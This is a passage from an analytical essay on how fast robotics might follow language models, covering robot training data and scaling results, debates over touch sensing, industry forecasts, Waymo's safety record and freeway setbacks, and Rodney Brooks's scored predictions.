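Zhang's first reason is that robot models are small. Most vision-language-action models have about 7 billion weights, whereas language models passed 100 billion weights years ago. His second reason is that they are trained on little hardware. Many teams can train a robot model on a few dozen graphics chips, or even just a few. He considers his third reason, the shortage of data about the physical world, the most serious.

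Model size is a poor measure of how far robots are behind language models. By size alone, robot models are more than six years behind, since GPT-3 already had 175 billion weights in mid-2020. But typical robot models are now smaller than the largest version of RT-2, which had 55 billion weights in 2023, even though robots have become more capable. Developers keep the models small partly because a robot has to respond in time. The number of chips is also a misleading measure, because a team that starts from an existing language model doesn't have to repeat its training.

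Zhang also has a commercial interest in the answer. In his conference speech, he called computing power the key to when robots would have their "ChatGPT moment", according to *国产GPU巨头：算力底座决定机器人“ChatGPT时刻”* (王, 2026). His company, Moore Threads, is expanding its computing clusters from ten thousand chips towards a hundred thousand and offers software for simulating robots, so it could gain sales if robots need bigger models and more simulated data. He may still be right, but he had more commercial reason to talk about computing power than about touch sensors.

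A five-year lag could take more or less than five years to close. If robots are now where language models were in 2021, they will match today's language models in 2031 only if they improve at the same rate as language models did. They could improve faster, because developers can build on the language models, or more slowly, because developers have to collect separate data for robots.

### Which milestone to count from

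Another way to estimate the lag is to match a milestone in robotics with one in language models. Understanding AI calls Google's RT-2 the "GPT-3 moment" for robotics because of its size and its success in new situations. GPT-3 appeared in mid-2020 and RT-2 in July 2023, so this comparison puts the lag at about three years.

ChatGPT came out about 29 months after GPT-3, and Claude Code about 56 months after GPT-3. If robots progress at the same pace from July 2023, their equivalent of ChatGPT would arrive at the end of 2025, and their equivalent of Claude Code in early 2028.

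But RT-2 isn't the only candidate. GPT-3 was also known for learning a new task from one or a few examples in its instructions. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, compares the company's newest robot model with GPT-3 for the same reason. Starting from that model doubles the lag:

| Robot model matched with GPT-3 | Lag | Equivalent of ChatGPT | Equivalent of Claude Code |
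|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2, July 2023 | About 3 years | December 2025 | March 2028 |
| GEN-1.5, August 2026 | About 6 years | January 2029 | April 2031 |

These dates show when the later milestones would arrive if robotics took exactly as long between them as language models did. They are not forecasts, because there is no particular reason to expect the same intervals. OpenAI turned GPT-3 into ChatGPT mostly by training it further on software it already had, whereas robot makers have to improve hands, collect data and make machines safe around people. The first date in the table has passed, and in November 2026 the head of Unitree, a leading maker of humanoids, said the ChatGPT moment was still to come.

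### A hundred thousand years of reading

The best-known estimate of the data shortage comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. In the *Science Robotics* editorial *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), he estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large model. The largest set of robot recordings made by remote control amounted to about one year, and people had collected it in under a year. At that rate, collecting a robot dataset as large as a chatbot's training data would take about 100,000 years.

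He used standard conversions from words and images to time. A reader who managed 250 words a minute, day and night, would get through this much in 100,000 years:

100,000 × 8,766 hours × 60 minutes × 250 words ≈ 13 trillion words

That is about three times the text in Olmo 3's main training run, so the figure is reasonable for a large model. But for the comparison to hold, an hour of robot movement must also be worth as much as an hour of reading, and robots must need as many hours as chatbots. Nobody has established either. A robot model that starts from a language model may need much less. Goldberg thinks robots may need more, because he considers their training much more complex (interview in The Robot Report, *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots*, 2025).

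The assumption about the speed of collection failed within months. In November 2025, Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* announced a much larger dataset, and others followed:

| Dataset | Hours | Years, day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Largest remote-control dataset in Goldberg's estimate, August 2025 | About 9,000 | 1 |
| GEN-0, November 2025 | 270,000 | 31 |
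| GEN-1, April 2026 | 500,000 | 57 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, July 2026 | Over 100,000 | Over 11 |

Most of this growth came from collecting data without a robot. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* reports that Generalist gives people wearable pincers that record what they see and how they move during manual work. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) similarly relies on hand-held grippers. An hour of work still produces only an hour of data, but people can collect it almost anywhere without an expensive robot.

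In November 2025, Generalist was adding 10,000 hours of data a week, or about 59 years of data every year. At that rate, collecting Goldberg's 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years. If the company instead doubled its half a million hours every year, it would get there in about 11 years. Generalist said collection was speeding up, but the increase in data between GEN-0 and GEN-1 is roughly what a steady 10,000 hours a week would produce.

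Estimates of how much data robots need are even less certain. 钛媒体's *具身智能，卡在哪*, an October 2026 article on what is holding robots back, cites the bank Nomura and a Chinese research institute for the estimate that robots need at least 10 million hours of data, against a world supply of about 500,000. Ten million hours is only about 1% of Goldberg's figure. The article puts the cost of remote-control data at 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour, so 10 million hours would cost roughly $0.7 billion to $1.5 billion, about as much as Physical Intelligence was seeking from investors in October. If 10 million hours is enough, a few rich companies can afford to buy the missing data, but Goldberg's total would cost almost ninety times as much.

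### Whether more data makes better robots

Companies spend this much on data because of what happened with language models, whose prediction errors fell in a regular way as developers added data, weights and computing. Researchers call such a regular relationship a scaling law. Generalist AI reports one for robots:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

L is the model's error in predicting the next movement, D is the amount of training data, and D_c and α are numbers the company fits to its results. If α were 0.1, for example, ten times as much data would cut the error by about 21%, and a hundred times as much would cut it by about 37%. Each further improvement therefore requires far more data than the last.

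Generalist also found that a model with 1 billion weights soon stopped benefiting from more data, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. This somewhat supports Zhang, since it suggests that models will have to grow along with the datasets.

A lower prediction error is useful only if the robot also completes its tasks more often. In blind comparisons on real robots, Generalist's models succeeded more often when they had pre-trained on more data. The best models reached 99% on some tasks, but only after the company added all of its recordings for those tasks, more than 550 hours. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that these results appeared on a company blog without peer review. It also says that robot recordings are so similar that much of a dataset behaves like repeated data. A thousand hours of folding the same towels may teach a robot much less than a thousand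 hours of varied housework.

Other teams have found improvement too. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) increased its pre-training data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours and reports rising success on 25 tasks, with broadly similar trends on three kinds of robot. The Chinese company AgiBot increased its recordings from real robots from 300 to 30,000 hours. According to 钛媒体, its model's average success rate on 100 basic tasks it had not trained for rose from 17.1% to 44.1%, with no clear sign of levelling off.

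A hundredfold increase in AgiBot's data therefore added 27 percentage points, or 13.5 for each tenfold increase. If that continued, reaching 80% would take:

30,000 × 10^((80 − 44.1) / 13.5) ≈ 14 million hours

This is close to the 10 million hours that the article cites, but two results from one company can't establish a trend. The tasks were also short. A job of five such tasks, each with an independent 80% chance of success, would succeed only about a third of the time.

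Predictable progress on one measure may not bring progress on another. *RoboJEPA* (2026) used the results of world models with up to 2 billion weights to find a formula that predicted the error of models with 4 and 8 billion. But this was the error in forecasting the next scene, which is not the same as success at a task. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) argues that researchers have mostly studied how data help robots cope with new objects and places, and that precision is a largely separate problem. For example, a robot could learn to find the keyhole in any door but still place the key two millimetres off.

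Researchers also have no established law for how a robot improves once it is at work. *Teach and Grow* (2026) notes that existing studies mostly measure what happens before a robot goes into use, or how extra computing helps it during a single attempt. They don't measure how quickly a robot turns experience on one job into skill at the next, which a buyer would want to know.

### What the fingertips know

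More data won't help much if it leaves out something essential. In September 2025, Brooks argued that this was the problem with training humanoids on video, as Tesla and Figure had announced they would do. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because people had already found ways to record the information that matters. Engineers working on telephones, for instance, had spent decades finding out which parts of a sound a listener needs.
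2. Human dexterity depends on touch and force.
3. Video records neither, and people have no established way of storing touch and playing it back.
4. Learning from video alone will therefore not make robots dexterous.

For the second step, Brooks describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, researchers have numbed her fingertips. She fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip. People can also feel the stretch and tension in their muscles, which a camera can't record.

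The woman still lit the match with numb fingertips, though. She had also relied on touch all her life, so her difficulty doesn't show how well someone who had learned without it could do. A reader of Brooks's essay raised the case of a woman who was born with no sense of touch and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity was very different from what factory work or nursing demands, and that nobody could use vision to find the right object inside a bag.

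That last example is hard to answer. Physical Intelligence's robots spread peanut butter without touch sensors, but their wrist cameras could see the knife and the bread. Cameras are much less useful when a hand is inside a bag or the fingers hide what they hold. Brooks's conclusion is therefore too strong if he means that video can't teach a robot useful chores, but quite plausible if he means that video can't teach everything a person does by hand.

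He also doesn't object to machine learning in general, and he praises MIT researchers who attached a robot hand to a glove. The wearer's fingers control the robot's fingers and feel some of the force on them, while sensors in the robot's hand record touch. Such data could fill the gap he describes, if the sensors last. According to the newsletter Second Thoughts, some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into a robotic fingertip, but none has made them tough enough for heavy use.

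### Video, simulation and robots at work

Video is attractive because there is so much of it. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, a third of his target. However, he thinks recovering exact finger movements from two-dimensional images is extremely difficult, and he doesn't expect researchers to solve this in the foreseeable future.

Models can still learn something from video. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) first trained robot models on video filmed from the point of view of people doing tasks, then trained them further and tested them on a simulated benchmark. Models trained without the video succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 71.2% for those trained on 100 hours of it and 80.0% for those trained on 10,000 hours. Between 100 and 10,000 hours, each tenfold increase added an average of 4.4 points. At that rate, getting from 80% to 90% would take almost two million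 hours. The study suggests that video helps more in unfamiliar situations. Video seems to be a useful supplement, but an inefficient way to gain the last few points of reliability.

Simulation can produce pictures and motor commands in any quantity. Ai, Dai and colleagues trained one walking controller on about 1,000 simulated bodies, including humanoids and four-legged robots, which could then operate real robots without further training. Objects are harder to simulate, partly because friction and tiny changes in shape are hard to measure. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water instead of carrying it.

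Zhang recommends simulation for rare events that are hard to film, such as the sudden change of light when a car leaves a tunnel. This is a sensible use, but it addresses a problem of vision, and better simulated lighting won't help a robot learn how slippery a wet plate is.

Generalist found a way around part of this difficulty. It gave GEN-1.5 a demonstration recorded in a simulator, and a real robot then did the task, although the model had never trained on simulated data. The demonstration only had to show what to do, because the model had presumably learned how objects behave from real recordings.

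Goldberg proposes putting robots to work and collecting data from them. He calls this "good old-fashioned engineering". Programmers use known physics and geometry to make a robot reliable enough to sell, and the data it records then helps to train better models. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. A person helps when a machine drops a package, which happens a few times an hour.

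Those 22 years of data far exceed the one-year dataset in the same editorial, but they record the same task repeated, at about seven seconds a package. They are excellent for sorting packages and much less useful for learning to make a bed. Goldberg accepts this and suggests moving gradually from one job to similar ones, as Ambi has done in going from sorting packages to stacking them. Customers pay for the data, which is a great advantage, but this approach could take a long time to produce robots that can work in a kitchen.

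### Learning what the task is for

Gordon Cheng of the Technical University of Munich doubts that robots need so much data. His team has had robots watch people handle exercise balls, slice bread and sort oranges. The robots are meant to work out what the person is trying to achieve rather than copy every movement. Yicai Global quotes him as saying that learning purposeful tasks this way "doesn't require a lot of data". He thinks developers may eventually be able to put a skill into a compressed file and send it to different robots.

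People learn this way. Someone who has watched a friend slice a loaf can slice a different loaf with a different knife, because they know that the goal is to get slices. But they also know how to hold a knife. A robot without that skill may squash the bread even if it understands the goal perfectly.

Generalist AI has the clearest evidence on how few examples a robot needs. Its GEN-1.5 model succeeded 59% of the time on ten short tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet, after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. With five minutes of recordings for each task and very little training, it reached 83%. In one case, the robot had seen only a brush used to sweep a block into a bowl. When given a dustpan, it scooped the block up and tipped it in, which looks a lot like pursuing a goal.

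However, the model had first spent more than eight months learning from Generalist's enormous collection of recordings. It needed very little data for each new task because it had already learned from so much data on other tasks. Cheng may be right that robots will learn new chores from a few examples, but this result gives no reason to think they can skip the earlier training. The company also chose the tasks and reported the scores itself.

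### Wang Xingxing's one to three years

Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, is much more optimistic than Zhang. He defines the ChatGPT moment as the point when a robot can complete about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings, with only spoken or written instructions. His estimates have moved closer during 2026:

| Date | Wang's estimate |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Two to three years, or five to ten if progress is slow |
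| 12 October | Possibly one to two years |
| 22 October | As early as 2027 |
| 4 November | A tipping point in 2027, with the remaining problems easing over one to three years |

Wang's main reason for the change is the progress of general-purpose AI. Lianhe Zaobao's *宇树王兴兴：具身智能最快明年迎ChatGPT时刻* (2026) reports that he showed robots using GPT-6 to draw, plan routes and find their way around without any training for those tasks. He also expects models to do more of the development. Unitree is testing a system in which a model writes code, collects data and retrains, with only occasional feedback from people. Feng, in *Unitree's Wang Xingxing sees tipping point for embodied robots' mass commercial adoption*, reports that Wang expects GPT-7 to overcome the remaining obstacles next year. Wang said his biggest mistake of the past decade was "not believing enough in AI".

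Sceptics have made that mistake repeatedly with language models, so Wang's optimism is worth taking seriously. But drawing and navigation mostly involve seeing and planning, which language models are already good at. Wang says that robots still fail in the last few millimetres before they grasp something. Global Times' *Humanoid robots may reach 'ChatGPT moment' in about two to three years* (2026) reports that in August he called the lack of "tactile feedback" the field's biggest bottleneck. He and Brooks therefore agree that robots lack this feedback, but they disagree about how soon a better model could make up for it.

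Independent tests point to the same weakness. 钛媒体 reports that in the RoboCurve test, GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of up to 95% at simple grasping but only 10% at inserting parts with millimetre precision. In September, Figure reported that its robots had completed 56% of 420 attempts at three chores in 30 unfamiliar homes. That is not far short of the success rate of at least 64% (80% of 80%) that Wang's definition implies, but his definition covers far more than three chores chosen by the manufacturer.

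Wang has been too hopeful before. In November 2025, he imagined that within a year someone might be able to ask any humanoid at a conference to fetch a glass of water, with no training for that venue. 鉅亨網's *具身智能即將爆發！王興興：未來兩年見真章 達到「這件事」就能稱王* reports that he offered this as an example of success, not as a firm prediction. 聯合新聞網's *宇樹：機器人明年應用放量* reports that a year later he told another conference that the best models were very close but not there yet.

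He also has a financial interest in Unitree's shares. The company listed in Shanghai the day before his August speech, and its share price rose 460% on the first day. Its warning to investors in October was more cautious than its founder's statements. Global Times' *Humanoid robots’ ‘ChatGPT moment’ could come by 2027* (2026) reports that the company described the industry as still in the early stages of commercialisation and pointed to the risk in its high share price.

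Goldberg, by contrast, told The Robot Report that humanoids would not be working as surgeons or butlers in two years, five years "or even 10 years". He and Wang could both be right, because a surgeon has to do much better than 80%. Wang Xiaogang, chairman of the robotics start-up ACE Robotics, expects the breakthrough by the end of 2027 and broad commercial use four to five years later, according to Reuters' *ACE Robotics chairman says robot brains will have 'ChatGPT moment'* (2026). That would put broad use in 2031 or 2032, near the middle of the range that experts gave in Beijing.

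## Self-driving cars and Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

The four or five years that Wang Xiaogang allows between breakthrough and broad commercial use would be very quick compared with self-driving cars. Of the robots the public already uses, driverless taxis are probably the best guide to how long it takes to get from a good demonstration to everyday service, because they have to cope with strangers, roadworks and bad weather.

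Rodney Brooks began building humanoid robots at MIT in 1992 and has founded companies that make robots for homes, factories and warehouses. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about cars, robots and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050.

### From Munich to San Francisco

Brooks first saw a talk showing a self-driving car in 1987, when the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns had one running on a freeway outside Munich. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks writes that people began to consider such cars practical only in 2007, when the American military research agency DARPA held its Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless cars. In 2012 he rode in one of Google's early cars, which took him onto Highway 101 and safely back to the office.

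That project became Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo has offered driverless rides in San Francisco since 2022 and in Los Angeles since 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). The San Francisco rides began 35 years after Dickmanns's car, 15 years after the Urban Challenge and ten years after Brooks's trip. Brooks's trip already looked much like a taxi ride, and Waymo's engineers presumably spent much of the next decade on situations that a single trip rarely includes, such as a flooded road or a police officer directing traffic.

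The service then grew quickly:

| Date | Rides a week |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 |
| May 2024 | About 50,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | Over 400,000 |
| May 2026 | 500,000 |

Waymo's weekly rides doubled about every five months up to April 2025. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* suggested that at this rate Waymo could reach a million rides a week by early 2026. The next doubling took 13 months, and Waymo set a target of a million for the end of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). In December, UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* still cited the figure of more than 500,000 from earlier in the year.

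### What companies promised

Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, lists 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that he collected from major executives in 2017. Eighteen had dates up to 2025, and by his reckoning not one had come true by the start of 2026. He chose the list and judged the results, but more recent promises are easy to check:

| Promise | Result |
|---|---|
| Tesla, October 2025: 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year | The chief executive changed this in November to doubling the fleet, which meant about 60 |
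| Tesla: service in six more cities, including Phoenix and Miami, by the end of 2025 | None |
| Waymo: Austin and Atlanta in 2025 | Both opened |
| Waymo: Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in 2026 | All five opened |

Tesla's promises about self-driving cars were far too hopeful, but its failures didn't show that driverless taxis were unrealistic, because Waymo was already selling rides in them.

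By November 2026 Waymo operated in 15 American cities. It does not publish its fleet size (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*), but a recall in spring 2026 covered 3,791 vehicles (Fox Business, *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*). At 500,000 rides a week, a fleet of that size would average about 19 rides per car per day.

The business still loses a lot of money. Alphabet's division for projects like Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, or $5.50 for every dollar it took in, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). The division includes other businesses, so not all of the loss is Waymo's. It lost $1.43 billion in the same quarter a year earlier, according to *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (Infobae, 2026), so growth has not yet brought the division closer to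 profit.

### The safety record

Waymo publishes its crash rates in five cities and compares them with those of human drivers. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles there with nobody behind the wheel. Its rates imply roughly these totals, which include crashes that were someone else's fault:

| Kind of crash | Expected from average human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
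| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 |

The cars do best at junctions, where they had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles instead of an expected 404. The improvement is smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of an expected 169, perhaps because a car can do little about a driver who hits it from behind.

Waymo made several choices in this comparison that could make its cars look safer than they are. For instance, it raised the human figure for injury crashes to account for the roughly 32% that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the cars would have had about 74% fewer injury crashes instead of 82%. Three serious crashes are also too few for a precise estimate, and the true reduction in them could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

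An earlier analysis of 56 million miles, which found 85% fewer serious injuries, has passed peer review, and the reinsurer Swiss Re has collaborated on research, but neither the analysis nor the Swiss Re research is fully independent of Waymo. The Los Angeles Times did its own review of the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government and found that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but that fewer than 1% of those in 2026 caused a suspected serious injury. Its later article, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), reports that the crash rate per mile is falling.

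Quartz (2026) reports that analysts object that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has mapped in advance. The figures for human drivers also leave out freeways, so the comparison provides little evidence of how safe the cars are there.

### The people behind a driverless car

On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across large parts of San Francisco, and stationary Waymos blocked busy junctions. The cars' software can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a request for a person to check the camera images and confirm. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that staff could not keep up with the requests. The company paused the service and had the cars pull over.

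An example with invented figures shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each car needs help once an hour, and a person takes 30 seconds to respond. Nine people can handle that. In a blackout, each car reaches a confusing signal every ten minutes of driving. Nine people can answer at most 1,080 requests an hour, or about one per car, so each car drives for ten minutes and then waits for about 45. The software is no worse, but the failures are no longer independent, and a support team large enough for an ordinary day is now much too small.

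Brooks writes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that Waymo's cars depend on three groups of people. Customer agents talk to passengers. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, for instance, or to turn left instead of right, but they do not steer it from moment to moment. Gig workers using an app called Honk earn about $20 for tasks like closing a door that a passenger left open.

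Brooks thinks whether driverless taxis make a profit will depend on how often humans have to intervene. Companies don't advertise this rate. He says people believe it is once every few miles, which is weak evidence. If that is right, a driverless taxi company saves less on wages than it appears to, though one remote worker can still serve many cars.

After the power cut, Waymo said it would give its cars more information about outages so they could act more decisively. Brooks suspects this means removing a safety check because too few people were available to carry it out. Waymo describes the check as an early precaution that it is adjusting to its present scale. Both could be true, and outsiders can't tell how often the human's answer differed from what the car would have done on its own.

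### The retreat from freeways

Brooks also writes that Waymo backed off from freeways on 19 May 2026 after several safety incidents. Waymo did back off, but his date seems slightly wrong. On 19 May a passenger, Elliot Slade, posted a video of his car speeding through a closed construction zone with police behind it, and two days later Waymo confirmed that it was pausing freeway rides. SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026) reports that a second video by Slade showed a remote operator taking over before the trouble began, so human help does not always prevent such incidents.

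Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. After a pause, it began restoring them on 29 July 2026, starting in Phoenix, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026). On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone on Highway 101, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard". Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (ABC News, 2026). The company says its recent construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

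In 2012, Google's car took Brooks along Highway 101 and back. Fourteen years later, its successors were still not reliable enough to drive the same road. Waymo says its cars get through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, so even one failure in 10,000 would mean about one a day, which is too rare for a demonstration to reveal.

The regulator objected partly because the cars had failed after a fix. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the November incidents followed an earlier restriction and corrections that Waymo made after May. The corrections took about two months, and the cars drove for another three months before it was clear that the corrections were not enough.

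### No earlier than

Brooks gives most of his predictions in the form "NET 2028", short for "no earlier than 2028". This means that the event will not happen before that year, and it allows the event to happen at any time afterwards, or never. "BY 2028" means that it will happen by then, and "NIML", for "not in my lifetime", means that it won't happen before 2050. Here are five of the predictions from 2018:

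| Prediction | Brooks's date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with any pick-up and drop-off points | NET 2032 | Waymo offers something very similar, but Brooks doesn't count it |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Waymo is in 15 cities |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | NET 2028 | Brooks knows of no robot that can do even one of them repeatedly |
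| A robot that carries a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | Laboratory demonstration NET 2025, in use NET 2028 | Brooks knows of no plausible demonstration |
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Brooks counts language models |

Brooks declared himself right about the 50 cities in the summer of 2026, about 18 months early. He expected Waymo to go from five cities to ten that year and did not see how it could grow fivefold in 2027. Waymo reached 15 instead. If it tripled again, it would be in 45 cities by the end of 2027. Brooks's margin is much smaller than he thought, but he will probably still be right, because he has not heard Waymo announce such a plan and some of its cities may not be among the 100 biggest.

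Brooks has better grounds for calling the elder care and delivery predictions early. A care robot has to let a person lean on it and lift them without hurting them, and he says no current robot can sense and control force well enough. In 2018 he had hoped that governments would pay for the necessary research as populations aged. For deliveries, he points out that a nine-year-old can climb unfamiliar steps, find a dark porch and put a parcel in an unfamiliar type of bin. The small robots that deliver food on some streets need at least three people for each delivery: one to load the food, one to take it out, and a remote operator in case of trouble.

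In March 2025, Brooks added a prediction that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", which he repeats in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. He expects that dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic by comparison, so the prediction is less extreme than it sounds. But he gives no test for "pathetic", so he and his critics might both claim to be right if a robot in 2036 could load any dishwasher but not tie a shoelace.

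### How good the record is

A "no earlier than" (NET) prediction comes true if nothing happens, and most predicted inventions don't arrive in any particular year. Someone who had written "NET 2100" beside every item in 2018 would have scored very well without knowing anything about robots. A NET date can also be much too early and still count as correct. If the first robot that can help elderly people wash and get out of bed arrives in 2060, Brooks's "NET 2028" will be scored as correct, though he now says the real date is much further away.

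Brooks predicted that a major city would ban human drivers from a large area no earlier than 2027 and no later than 2031. No city has seriously considered it, so his earliest date is right and his latest date is, in his words, "in grave danger". Of his dated predictions about robots' abilities, only the one about dexterous hands has both an earliest and a latest date. He expects such hands to be generally available by 2040, and adds "I hope!"

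Brooks's dates were still informative when he published them, because executives were promising driverless cars within a few years, and he was much closer to the truth than they were. He also predicted, at a time when many people called him a pessimist, that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. In 2025 their share was below 8.5%.

But Brooks grades himself, and the results depend heavily on his definitions. He decided to count taxis that get remote help for the 50-city prediction, which made it easier for Waymo to prove him wrong, but he does not count them for the single-city prediction. In January 2025, he admitted that Waymo's service looked and felt like what he had predicted for 2032. He qualified this, in what he calls "hemming and hawing", by saying that it was not what everyone had expected because people were still involved.

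By the looser definition, Brooks was about eight years too pessimistic about driverless taxis. There is a reasonable case for the stricter definition, since companies had promised cars that needed no people at all, and Waymo still sometimes drops him somewhere other than his house. But a passenger who crosses San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat has most of what the prediction described.

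Brooks's prediction about the "next big thing" also counts as correct only on a generous reading. He got the timing right, and he correctly expected that researchers had already published the key idea. But he did not foresee that it would be language models, which are a form of deep learning, the technology that the next big thing was supposed to go beyond.

Brooks does mark some of his predictions as failures. In his January 2026 scorecard he said he had been too optimistic in expecting a conversational agent with a long memory to be in use in 2025. But a newer judgement in the same scorecard, that Tesla was years away from any realistic deployment of a taxi without a steering wheel and might never manage it, already looks doubtful. By mid-November 2026 Tesla had launched its Cybercab in Austin, though federal safety officials opened an investigation the next day. Brooks may still be right,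 because a launch is a long way from a dependable service.

Brooks also stands to gain from doubts about humanoids. His company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots. He says these robots have an advantage over Waymo's cars because they work without remote operators.

### Four time scales

Brooks thinks bad forecasts often come from confusing four processes that take very different lengths of time:

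| Process | Brooks's figure | His example |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a research idea into a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | Neural networks, from the first model in 1943 to the image-recognition breakthrough of 2012 |
| Hype | No fixed figure, but very fast | Advertisements for AI agents, absent from San Francisco's buses in mid-2025 and soon on most of those with AI advertisements |
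| Using a product at scale | Typically 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux, begun in 1991 and adopted by Microsoft in 2012 |
| Changing the world economy | Over 50 years of use at scale | Electricity in homes, air travel and shipping containers |

He says a laboratory success often sets off a gold rush, with researchers announcing a major improvement every six months or so. People then assume that factories, customers and the economy will move as fast. Self-driving cars fit his account well. Even after 39 years, Waymo's fleet is tiny compared with the number of cars in San Francisco.

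His figures are less convincing for software. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI little more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, far sooner than his 20 years. Brooks could reply that rebuilding a business around a chatbot takes longer than trying one. The companies in McKinsey's survey that use agents more widely without reporting more effect on profits would be evidence for this. His 20 years would then be an estimate of how long organisations take to change, and a technology can reach many people well before that.

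A reader commenting on Brooks's essay asked whether AI was compressing cycles of 20 to 50 years into perhaps ten. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, and that the reader simply wanted to live at a special time. His reply addresses the reader's motives more than the evidence. AI has already cut some software projects from a year to less than two weeks, and Anthropic's assessment suggests that it is speeding up AI research too.

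AI can speed up only some of the work on self-driving cars. It might have helped Waymo's engineers write their freeway corrections in days instead of weeks. It would have helped them less in finding out whether the corrections worked, because the cars still had to meet enough real construction zones. The regulator also wants proof before it lifts the ban. Simulation could shorten the testing, but it has to include strange situations that engineers have not yet thought of.

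### Avoiding contact and making it

Driving is physically easier than housework, partly because a car has to avoid touching things, while a household robot has to touch them all day. A car's software can steer around a bin without estimating how heavy or slippery it is, but a robot that picks up the bin has to estimate both. Brooks thinks the robots' training data lack information about touch. He also notes that a driver has three controls, for steering, engine power and braking, whereas a humanoid has about 80 joints and has to keep its balance. Roads are also more orderly than homes, with lanes, signs and rules that everyone is supposed to follow.

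In other ways the household robot's task is easier. It can move slowly, and most of its mistakes will break something like a plate rather than kill someone. Robot makers can start from models that already recognize household objects, which nobody could do in 1987. They can also choose a few safe chores and sell a robot that does those well. A self-driving taxi has to handle whatever is on the road between the passenger and the destination, although Waymo also began in limited areas.

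The history of the car therefore gives only a rough idea of how long household robots will take, because the estimate depends on which demonstration we count from. If Physical Intelligence's chores of December 2025 correspond to the Urban Challenge of 2007, the same 15 years would put paid household service in its first cities around 2040. If they correspond to Dickmanns's car of 1987, the date would be around 2060. Holson, who set those chores, expects home robots in about 2032 at the earliest. The chores are more like Dickmanns's demonstration in one respect, since the robots did each of them in a setting their makers had prepared. But robot makers now have far more money, computing and data than Dickmanns had, so 2060 looks too late for a robot that does a few chores, though perhaps not for one that can get an elderly person safely out of the bath.

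## Humanoid robots promised, delivered and possible to build

At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December 2026, chief executive Elon Musk said he expected the company to be making a useful version of Optimus, its humanoid robot, at scale around the end of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026). He has given many dates for Optimus before. Even if this one is right, factories will need time to build robots in large numbers, and manufacturers will have to show that the robots are safe around people.

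### Musk's dates for Optimus

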